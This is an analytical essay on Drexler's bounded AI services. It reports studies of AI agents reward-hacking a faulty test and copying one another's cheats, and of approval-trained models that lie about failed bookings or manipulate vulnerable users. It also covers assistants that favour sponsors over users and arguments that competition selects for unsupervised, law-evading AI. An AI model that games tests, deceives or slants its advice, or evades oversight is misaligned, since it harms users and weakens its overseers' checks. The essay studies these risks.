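Drexler expects AI to do much of the checking. Some services would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. This could continue as AI improves because the critics would improve too. He also relies on his argument that varied AI systems would find it hard to collude. AI critics would work quickly, so people could get a second opinion without much delay.

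*Some Simple Economics of AGI* is more pessimistic about using AI to check AI. If the AI checking the work has the same blind spots as the AI doing it, it will miss the same errors, and companies will use more AI because they rely on its checks. The paper's model represents this by making AI drift away from human intent much faster when AI does the checking, but how much faster is an assumption.

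*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence on both views. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and instructed them not to cheat and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Cheating included, for example, writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

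In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer recognised this kind of cheating even though it ran on the same model as the workers. That counts against the strongest form of the blind-spot argument, though this cheating was fairly easy to see in the code. But the rejected work stayed in a record that other agents could read. Of 172 agents who saw a cheat there, 59 cheated too, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected.

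Agents copied a cheat much more often when it had been accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The cheat was accepted by an automatic rule that relied on the faulty test. Adding a line saying that a later audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, and 82 percent cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheat led 30 percent of agents to cheat three rounds after it appeared. Warnings kept this figure to 12 percent.

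Drexler's argument about collusion does not cover this behaviour, because the agents had no joint plan to deceive anyone and each copied a method that seemed to work. His emphasis on diversity seems better supported, since one of the models Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An economy that used several different models might therefore include some that would not copy cheats.

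The experiments are narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used one model for most, and tested only programming problems with a single faulty test. The habit also did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the system accepts any work. People could also spend more of their time checking the tests. An hour spent correcting a test that 1,000 agents rely on works out to 3.6 seconds per agent, far less than the five minutes it would take to approve each agent's work.

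### Whether leaders want to keep their authority

Drexler's prediction that leaders will hold on to strategic decisions was debated publicly in November 2026. Some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). The Axios article also cites past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who described a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources among people. He said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

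Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that efficiency did not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

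Other leaders supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on those limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

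These statements fit Drexler's prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because few executives would announce a plan to give up human control during a public backlash against AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human agency without substantially changing what they build. His own distinction between governing and completing tasks also has a problem, because automating enough tasks, such as the supermarket's price changes, can change how an economy works without anyone deciding to hand it over.

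Leaders may also give up authority they would prefer to keep. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry largely expects machines to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged the audience to reject that expectation.

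Drexler thought automated AI research needed little supervision, but Amodei wants it closely supervised. Castro reports Amodei's warning that AI systems that build their successors too autonomously could improve faster than people can control or adapt to. Amodei said companies may need to slow or stop such work when human supervision is inadequate. By Amdahl's law, the faster the automated research becomes, the more progress a company gives up by waiting for a person to approve the next step.

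## How AI services shape the demand they answer

Demand shaping means changing what people want or ask for, rather than meeting the wants they already have. An economy can fulfill every human request and still drift from human interests if its services help produce those requests. A human approval step protects people only if their decision reflects what they want, and an AI service that benefits from approval has an incentive to influence that decision.

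### Three ways to score an adviser

A developer might train an AI adviser to produce good results, or to give advice that would produce good results if the client followed it. Drexler argues that only the first aim gives the system a reason to manipulate the client. Advice that nobody follows produces no results, so an adviser scored on results has to get its advice accepted. Drexler expects such a system to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

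Suppose a homeowner asks an AI service how to lower the heating bill. The plain answer is to insulate the loft, which is worth $1,000 to the homeowner, but the work is dirty, so only half of homeowners do it. A slanted answer recommends a new thermostat, exaggerates the savings and leaves out the loft. The thermostat is worth $600, and 95 percent of homeowners follow the advice. A third answer praises a handsome electric heater that costs $200 more than it saves, and 99 percent buy it.

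If v is the value of the advice when followed and p is the chance that the client follows it, an adviser scored on results gets pv. An adviser scored on value if followed gets v, and one that earns a fee for each acceptance gets p:

| Advice | Value if followed (v) | Chance of acceptance (p) | Score on results (pv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the loft | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Buy the thermostat | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |
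| Buy the heater | −2 | 99% | −2.0 |

The adviser scored on results recommends the thermostat, and the one scored on the value its advice would have if followed recommends the loft. The adviser paid per acceptance recommends the heater, because its fee does not depend on value.

Homeowners as a group come out ahead with the thermostat advice. Of every 100, the 50 who would have insulated lose 4 each, but 45 who would have done nothing gain 6 each, for a net gain of 70. A well-meaning adviser might slant its answers for that reason. But slanted answers keep homeowners from weighing the options themselves and leave them unprotected if the adviser is wrong about what is good for them. If a clearer explanation persuaded more than 57 percent of homeowners to insulate, the plain answer would also produce the larger total gain, and the adviser would no longer have that reason to slant it.

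Scoring advice on its value if followed works less well when the score comes from measured outcomes, because that value can be measured only among clients who follow the advice. Suppose insulation saves 15 units in large houses and 5 in small ones, and clients are evenly split between the two. An adviser that discourages owners of small houses raises the average saving among its followers from 10 to 15 without improving anyone's advice. To prevent this, the developer would have to estimate what the advice would be worth to every client, including those who ignore it, and use that estimate as the score.

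### Competition for approval

Drexler concedes that competition may favour AI advisers that appeal to clients over those that serve them well. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, he writes, the most attractive advice will often harm the client, much as the most eye-catching news is often false. He also compares such advice to food that stimulates appetite regardless of its effect on health. He calls the resulting policy questions potentially intractable.

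The concession weakens his argument that optimisation confines a service to its task. If an adviser is paid each time a client accepts its advice, influencing the client is the task, so optimisation strengthens that influence. The adviser can do this while staying within every limit on time and resources and stopping once the client accepts.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can produce this behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip.

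In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2 percent did so, the model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A test on average users would probably miss this behaviour, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it.

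Remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, which improved scores on the safety tests but did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to subtler steering. Training over longer conversations did not make the behaviour significantly worse, although some earlier researchers had predicted it would. Language models played all the users, so the experiments show what behaviour this training rewards but do not measure how often real people would fall for it.

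El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition more directly. They had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the winners. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the version of the training that also taught the models to predict what the audience thought:

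| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. After training, for example, one model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's rate of disinformation on social media fell. The headline figures for sales, a 6.3 percent gain in sales and a 14 percent rise in misrepresentation, come from different training methods, so the trade-off is less neat than they suggest.

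After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won only about 50.5% of its sales contests. Llama's improvement carried over to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether those people would have been happy with the products.

### Galbraith, Hayek and learned wants

A supplier can also change what people want without telling them anything false, and economists have long disagreed about whether that is a problem. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production, through advertising and salesmanship, creates many of the wants it then satisfies. He called this the "dependence effect." More output therefore doesn't prove that people are better off, because they might not have missed the extra goods if no one had produced them.

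Galbraith objected to a circular defense of production: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* points out that he accepted the case for satisfying even frivolous wants, as long as they were people's own. In *The Dependence Effect*, the chapter that sets out the argument, he imagines a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Finding him shirts would be a kindness, unless he had raised the demons himself and each shirt stirred them to greater effort, in which case he might be better off with fewer demons.

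Friedrich Hayek answered in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that, beyond a few needs such as food and shelter, people learn what to want by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would want novels if no one had written one, but that does not make literature worthless. Hayek also denied that any one producer could determine what people want, since each producer's efforts are only one influence among many.

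Hayek is right that the origin of a want doesn't determine its value. His point about producers depends more on circumstances. A shopper who sees rival advertisements can discount them all, whereas someone who asks a single AI assistant gets the options, the comparison and the recommendation from one source. The assistant can also answer each doubt the shopper raises.

An AI assistant can shape demand without being more persuasive than a human salesperson. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour, and a later review of eight studies that found no significant overall difference between the two. But a company can give every customer a personal AI salesperson at the same time, which it could never afford with human staff.

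### Whether people keep a want once they know its source

A usable test has to accept the love of novels and reject the wants that the demons create. One candidate is whether people still endorse a want after they learn how they came to have it. The tester would tell them who influenced them, by what means and for whose profit, and then let them reverse the choice at no cost. Someone who learned to love opera from a teacher would still love it after hearing this. The homeowner who bought the heater would probably return it.

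The test needs a comparison group, because people change their minds for many reasons. It should measure changed decisions as well as suspicious tactics, because a model could use many manipulative cues and change nobody's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The studies count how often a model uses manipulative cues, and compare changes in people's beliefs and behaviour with the changes in people who only read information cards.

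Informed endorsement can go wrong in two ways. People may reject a good product because they resent the sales tactics, or endorse a harmful habit because the influence has already changed their standards. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for an early sign of the second problem in real conversations, where an AI tells users what they should value instead of helping them clarify their own values. Asking again after some months, and checking whether people still enjoy what they chose, would catch some cases that a single question misses.

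### Choosing a book with an AI salesperson

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with real shoppers that comes close to this test. In it, 2,012 frequent e-book readers were asked to pick a book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which had been randomly labelled as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

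Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The experimenters then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone make that decision again:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher places in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
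| First places in the chat's list | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Persuasion had a very large effect on which book people chose. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce this effect. Putting sponsored books first in the chat, with neutral descriptions, did not significantly change people's choices compared with the search page.

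Most participants stood by their choices. About 35 percent had kept their book at first. Learning the truth lowered that share by about 5 points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade. Part of that drop may be annoyance at the sponsorship itself, since the share also fell by 3.2 points in the group that got neutral descriptions, whose choices the promotion had barely changed.

By the test of informed endorsement, then, persuasion mostly moved people between books they found about equally acceptable. But the stakes were low. Nearly everyone in a pilot gave up the book for $2, so few participants can have cared much which one they got. Someone who talks to an AI system about a mortgage has far more to lose from a poor choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also cautions that no existing study of sponsored recommendations treats a person's product choice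 as a measure of how much they benefit.

The chatbots did not make people want books more. Salvi and colleagues predicted that shoppers who used a chatbot would be more likely to keep their book than those who used the search page, but found no significant difference. People enjoyed the chat more than the search page, but they did not feel surer of their choice or more likely to read the book. This matters for Galbraith's argument, which is about wants that would not otherwise exist. Moving a sale from one author to another can be unfair to authors and worse for the reader, but it does not increase total production.

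### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. A language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then auctions the ad space (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

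Ad revenue has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a pace that may not last. Even $3 billion a year is only about $2.50 per weekly user.

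It is less clear that the ads change what people buy. Days before OpenAI announced the first billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads did not perform, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). In the book experiment, the closest match to these ads was a chat that put sponsored items first but described them neutrally, and it had little effect. The large effects came from a chatbot that argued for the sponsor in its own answers.

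Ads also benefit users by helping to pay for a free version of ChatGPT, which people who cannot afford a subscription can use. But they give the company a second customer in every conversation. The user wants a good answer, while the advertiser, who pays instead of the user, wants a sale.

### Shopping assistants with two clients

An AI assistant that books flights may work for the traveller while its owner earns a commission from certain airlines. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in this position. They asked each model to prioritise the sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

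Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. When asked about a relevant problem, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, 71 percent of the time.

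These are recommendations to imaginary travellers, so they do not show how many real people would pay double for a flight. The range of results also shows that language models need not have this slant. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested date from 2025, and a company could train a newer one to favour either the traveller or the airline.

Users may be able to protect themselves fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations. A request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, though this remedy does not apply to harmful products. It also helps only people who suspect that they need it. In the book experiment, fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias when a chatbot tried to persuade them without a warning.

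A table of options would also not reveal a slant in the assistant's questions. Like the conversational service in Drexler's design example, a shopping assistant first asks what the client wants, and its questions can steer the client without recommending anything. If it asks a laptop buyer about screen quality but never about battery life, the buyer may end up with a specification that suits the sponsor, and every later service will follow that specification.

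The law gives users little help when an assistant also serves other interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a conversational assistant has no fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or lawyer to put the client's interests first. If a user's interests conflict with an advertiser's, the assistant could favour the advertiser without telling the user. Website publishers have a competing interest too, because they want assistants to pass on the ads on their pages, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out. The companies that run the assistants earn nothing from those ads, and users would rather not see them.

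Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research products and that about 23 percent made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. If assistants start to buy without asking, a slanted recommendation would lead directly to a purchase. The user's signed price limits would still apply, but a sponsored product can fall within them and still cost more than its rival.

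### Companions that people want more and like less

Companion services offer conversation, friendship or romance with an AI character. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) that Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI had together gained hundreds of millions of users by 2025. Lawsuits over the deaths of young users, including some against Character.AI, led to changes in safeguards. These services are the best place to look for Galbraith's demons, because talking to a companion may itself increase the desire for one.

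Kirk and colleagues tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The experimenters adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions told jokes, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the colder ones avoided this. The experimenters also assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss politics.

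At first, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to a warm version showed more attachment, feeling sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also ended the trial with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had made no difference to their intentions.

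Psychologists call the enjoyment of something "liking" and the drive to seek it "wanting". Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how both changed:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |

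The 23 percent include people who talked to cold versions, so warmth did not cause all of these cases. It accounts for about one extra case in every 23 people, or one in 11 when they also discussed personal matters. These people's growing desire for the service was a poor guide to how much they enjoyed it.

The month of conversations neither helped nor harmed participants much. Warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection compared with cold ones. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Average effects in a general population could still hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users, and a month is short compared with how long some people use an AI companion.

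This is better evidence of created demand than the book experiment, because the service increased the desire for more of itself without improving people's lives in any way the trial could measure. It still does not prove decoupling from human demand, because the largest group enjoyed the AI more as they came to want it more, and nobody asked participants whether they endorsed their new wants after learning what had caused them. National accounts would record a companion subscription as final demand whether it bought comfort or only relieved a craving the service had produced.

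Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Participants grew to like the colder versions more over time, which suggests that a colder product could keep its users, but a supplier that judged its products by first impressions would not discover this.

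## When competition favours autonomous suppliers and when it does not

Suppliers can win customers by shaping what people want or by spending less on human direction. Selection for autonomy occurs when suppliers that need less human direction gain market share from those that need more. If this selection is strong enough, an economy of bounded services could become one of autonomous agents without anyone deciding that it should.

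### A market with two kinds of supplier

Suppose that a city has many bookkeeping firms that use AI. Bounded suppliers do the job a client orders and stop. Autonomous suppliers run on a standing instruction to make money, so their software looks for clients, sets prices and chooses new lines of work. If the autonomous suppliers' sales grow faster than the bounded suppliers' sales by D a year, their share of the market, s, changes at the rate

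ds/dt = s(1 − s)D

The share rises slowly at first because few autonomous suppliers exist to expand, and slowly at the end because few customers remain to be won. D is their yearly advantage, as a fraction of sales:

D = savings − liability − discount

Savings are the costs of human direction that an autonomous supplier avoids. Liability is what it pays, on average, for the damage it does. The discount is how much less buyers will pay for its work because they are wary of it. Under the equation, the share takes ln(19)/D years, or about 2.94/D, to rise from 5 to 50 percent.

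With made-up values of 0.30 for savings, 0.15 for liability and 0.10 for the discount, D is 0.05 and the rise takes about 59 years. If the law freed autonomous suppliers from all liability, D would be 0.20 and the rise would take about 15 years. If liability were 0.30, D would be −0.10 and the autonomous suppliers' share would shrink.

The discount may also depend on the share. People may distrust a bookkeeper that nobody supervises, but an AI system that buys bookkeeping for another autonomous firm may not mind. Suppose that the discount is 0.25(1 − s), so that it disappears once every firm is autonomous. Then

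D = 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25s − 0.10

Below a share of 40 percent, D is negative and autonomous suppliers lose ground, while above it D is positive and they take over the market. The same technology and laws can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on the starting share.

### Two arguments that autonomy will win

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. In the market model, bounded services are an unstable equilibrium if D is positive when s is close to zero, because a single autonomous entrant would then grow. This condition holds in the first example but not in the example with a threshold, where a lone entrant would fail unless many others entered at about the same time.

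Gwern expects large savings, both because people are slow and because agents should be more capable. Gwern also argues that buyers want results rather than advice, just as a driver wants to arrive rather than receive good directions. But a bounded service can deliver results too, as Drexler's self-driving car does. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse", and liability or distrust could make them so.

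In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks draws a broader conclusion from evolutionary theory. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None requires genes. AI systems should meet all three, because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy those that do well.

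In a fictional scenario, Hendrycks describes how a company might gradually give its AI more autonomy. At first, the company describes each advertisement it wants in detail. After a successful year, it asks only for a new campaign based on what has worked before. With goals this open, it may also give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies in the scenario also set limits, but an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told not to break it, so the less scrupulous company tends to do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense that they spread at people's expense whether or not they intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also uses "selfish" for AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand.

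Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual has, and a bar marks an average. If z is 1 for an autonomous supplier and 0 for a bounded one, the average of z is the autonomous share, s. The covariance then equals s(1 − s) times the difference in growth between the two kinds, the same expression as in the market model. The last term covers suppliers that change from one kind to the other.

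The equation holds whichever kind grows faster, so Lewontin's conditions show that selection will happen but not what it will favour. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, competition favoured the browser that served people better. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, despite Microsoft's monopoly, because it was slow, insecure and failed to display many pages properly. Hendrycks fairly warns that a product can also spread by only appearing useful. But a company whose AI breaks the law gains from it only if the law-breaking earns more than it costs in fines and lost customers. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and cooperation could change that balance.

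### Narayanan and Kapoor on control that pays

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect competition to favour companies that keep AI under control. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They agree with Gwern that requiring human approval of every action will usually fail, either because the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny or because the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". But they regard such approval as only one extreme form of control.

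Companies can also audit a system before and during use, monitor it and call a person when it behaves unexpectedly, or install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold. They can give it access only to what its task requires. These methods take much less human time than approving every action. In the market model, cheaper control reduces the savings from autonomy. If bounded suppliers used these methods to cut those savings from 0.30 to 0.20, D would fall from 0.05 to −0.05 and autonomous suppliers would lose market share.

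Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets always reward safety. Mining companies, steamboat operators and meatpackers all cut corners when workers or customers bore the cost, and customers often couldn't tell which product was safe. The race to cut corners ended once regulation made companies bear those costs.

Their main recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, has the best safety record and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence, while Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Waymo may also have had better technology or more patient owners. Safety is also separate from human control in this case, because Waymo succeeded by removing the driver, although a passenger still orders each trip.

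Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between new AI methods, the products built on them, the early use of those products, and later changes in how people work. He expects the full effects to take decades. As of 2026, most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which gives this view some support.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. In the market model, for example, when D is 0.20, the autonomous share takes eight years to rise from 1 to 5 percent and another fifteen to reach 50 percent. Someone watching the market during those first eight years might conclude that little was happening.

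People may also keep formal control while handing most decisions to AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* points to an interview in which Narayanan describes a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. Such a company would still have a person in charge, but it would be much closer to an autonomous supplier than "human control" suggests.

### Buyers that do not mind autonomous sellers

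The threshold at 40 percent exists because AI buyers are less wary than people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of questions for economists, suggest this might happen because agents of one type may work better with others of the same type, so each new user makes that type more valuable, as with telephones. A type could also become less valuable as it spreads, if buyers prefer something different or a rarer type learns to exploit the common one. If the discount were 0.25s, for example, autonomous suppliers would stop growing once they held 60 percent of the market.

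For now, businesses run by AI sell almost entirely to people, so they face nearly the full discount. An economy could cross the threshold without any improvement in the sellers if companies hand their purchasing to AI that compares only price and delivery time, because wary human buyers would then make up less of the market.

AI that buys on people's behalf could also distort what the economy produces. Hadfield and Koh note that an assistant will sometimes misjudge what its user wants. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and unbiased. But if millions of assistants share a bias toward one marketplace or type of product, prices no longer reflect what people want. Suppliers who follow those prices will then make too much of the wrong things, even if every supplier is a bounded service.

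Armies are the buyers least likely to demand a discount on autonomous systems, since an enemy's faster weapons may leave them no choice but to use them. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that pressure to operate more drones is turning those pilots into rubber stamps. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics, so their optimism about markets is weak evidence about military use, where human control may be hardest to keep.

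### When buyers cannot tell the difference

Buyers can pay less for autonomous work only if they can recognise it. Suppose clients receive tidy accounts from every bookkeeping firm and cannot tell which firms are autonomous. They may trust all bookkeepers less, but they pay every firm the same price, so the discount no longer affects the competition. D then rises from 0.05 to 0.15, and the autonomous share reaches half in about 20 years instead of 59. A reliable label would restore the price difference without a ban.

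Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which this failure has far worse effects. Machines can produce either consumer goods or copies of themselves, and some are "mutants" that each tend to make more than one copy. If nobody can perfectly distinguish mutants from ordinary machines, the price system fails to direct resources to the machines that serve people. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over until machines produce only more machines and human consumption falls to zero.

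This is von Neumann's economy without consumers, except that nobody has to choose to reinvest everything. It is the clearest theoretical case in which competition alone causes decoupling. But the result requires detection to stay imperfect while the mutants spread, and the machines' owners would have more reason to inspect them as consumption fell. Bounded services also make copies only when someone orders a copy, so mutants could spread among them only through orders that nobody examined.

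Records of past behaviour could help buyers tell suppliers apart. Hadfield and Koh suggest registering agents much as countries register companies and people. They warn that keeping records for a long time can also do harm, for example by sending all the business to a few agents with old, favourable ones. An agent might also erase or falsify its record if the system allowed it.

### Who pays for the damage

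Liability is the part of D that governments control most directly. In the example with a threshold, each extra 0.05 of liability raises the threshold by 20 percentage points. At 0.30, autonomous suppliers lose at every share. But a supplier may be unable to pay the damages it owes.

Suppose an autonomous bookkeeping firm has yearly sales of $10 million and a 1.5 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1.5 million a year, or 0.15 of sales, as in the first example. If the firm has only $10 million in assets, its victims can collect no more than that, so the expected payment falls to $150,000, or 0.015 of sales. D then rises to 0.185, and the autonomous share reaches half in about 16 years. A careful company with large assets would have to pay for all the damage it caused, so strict liability can favour firms that are too poor to pay. Compulsory insurance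 would correct this, because an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge the firm at least $1.5 million a year.

In 2026, however, many insurers were trying to avoid the risk. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from business liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harm from advertising. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too.

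Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep covering AI. They are mostly clarifying how existing policies apply rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies are usually written for cases involving a hacker or a stolen password. If a company gives an agent access to its network and the agent exposes private data while fixing a security flaw, there may be no attacker and no unauthorised access. Some insurers may also refuse to treat a costly decision as a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed. Insurers have received few claims so far, so they have little basis for setting prices.

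An insurance exclusion moves the cost of damage from the insurer to the company, but doesn't reduce the damage or the company's legal responsibility. This gives a solvent company a reason to restrict its agents, if it has noticed the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, said in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have not.

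Insurance could also make autonomy easier to sell. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Blocking would reduce the damage agents do, but insurance would also make buyers less wary, so the insured agents might gain market share faster.

### Rules in force and rules postponed

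The best-known legal duty to keep people in control is in the European Union's AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

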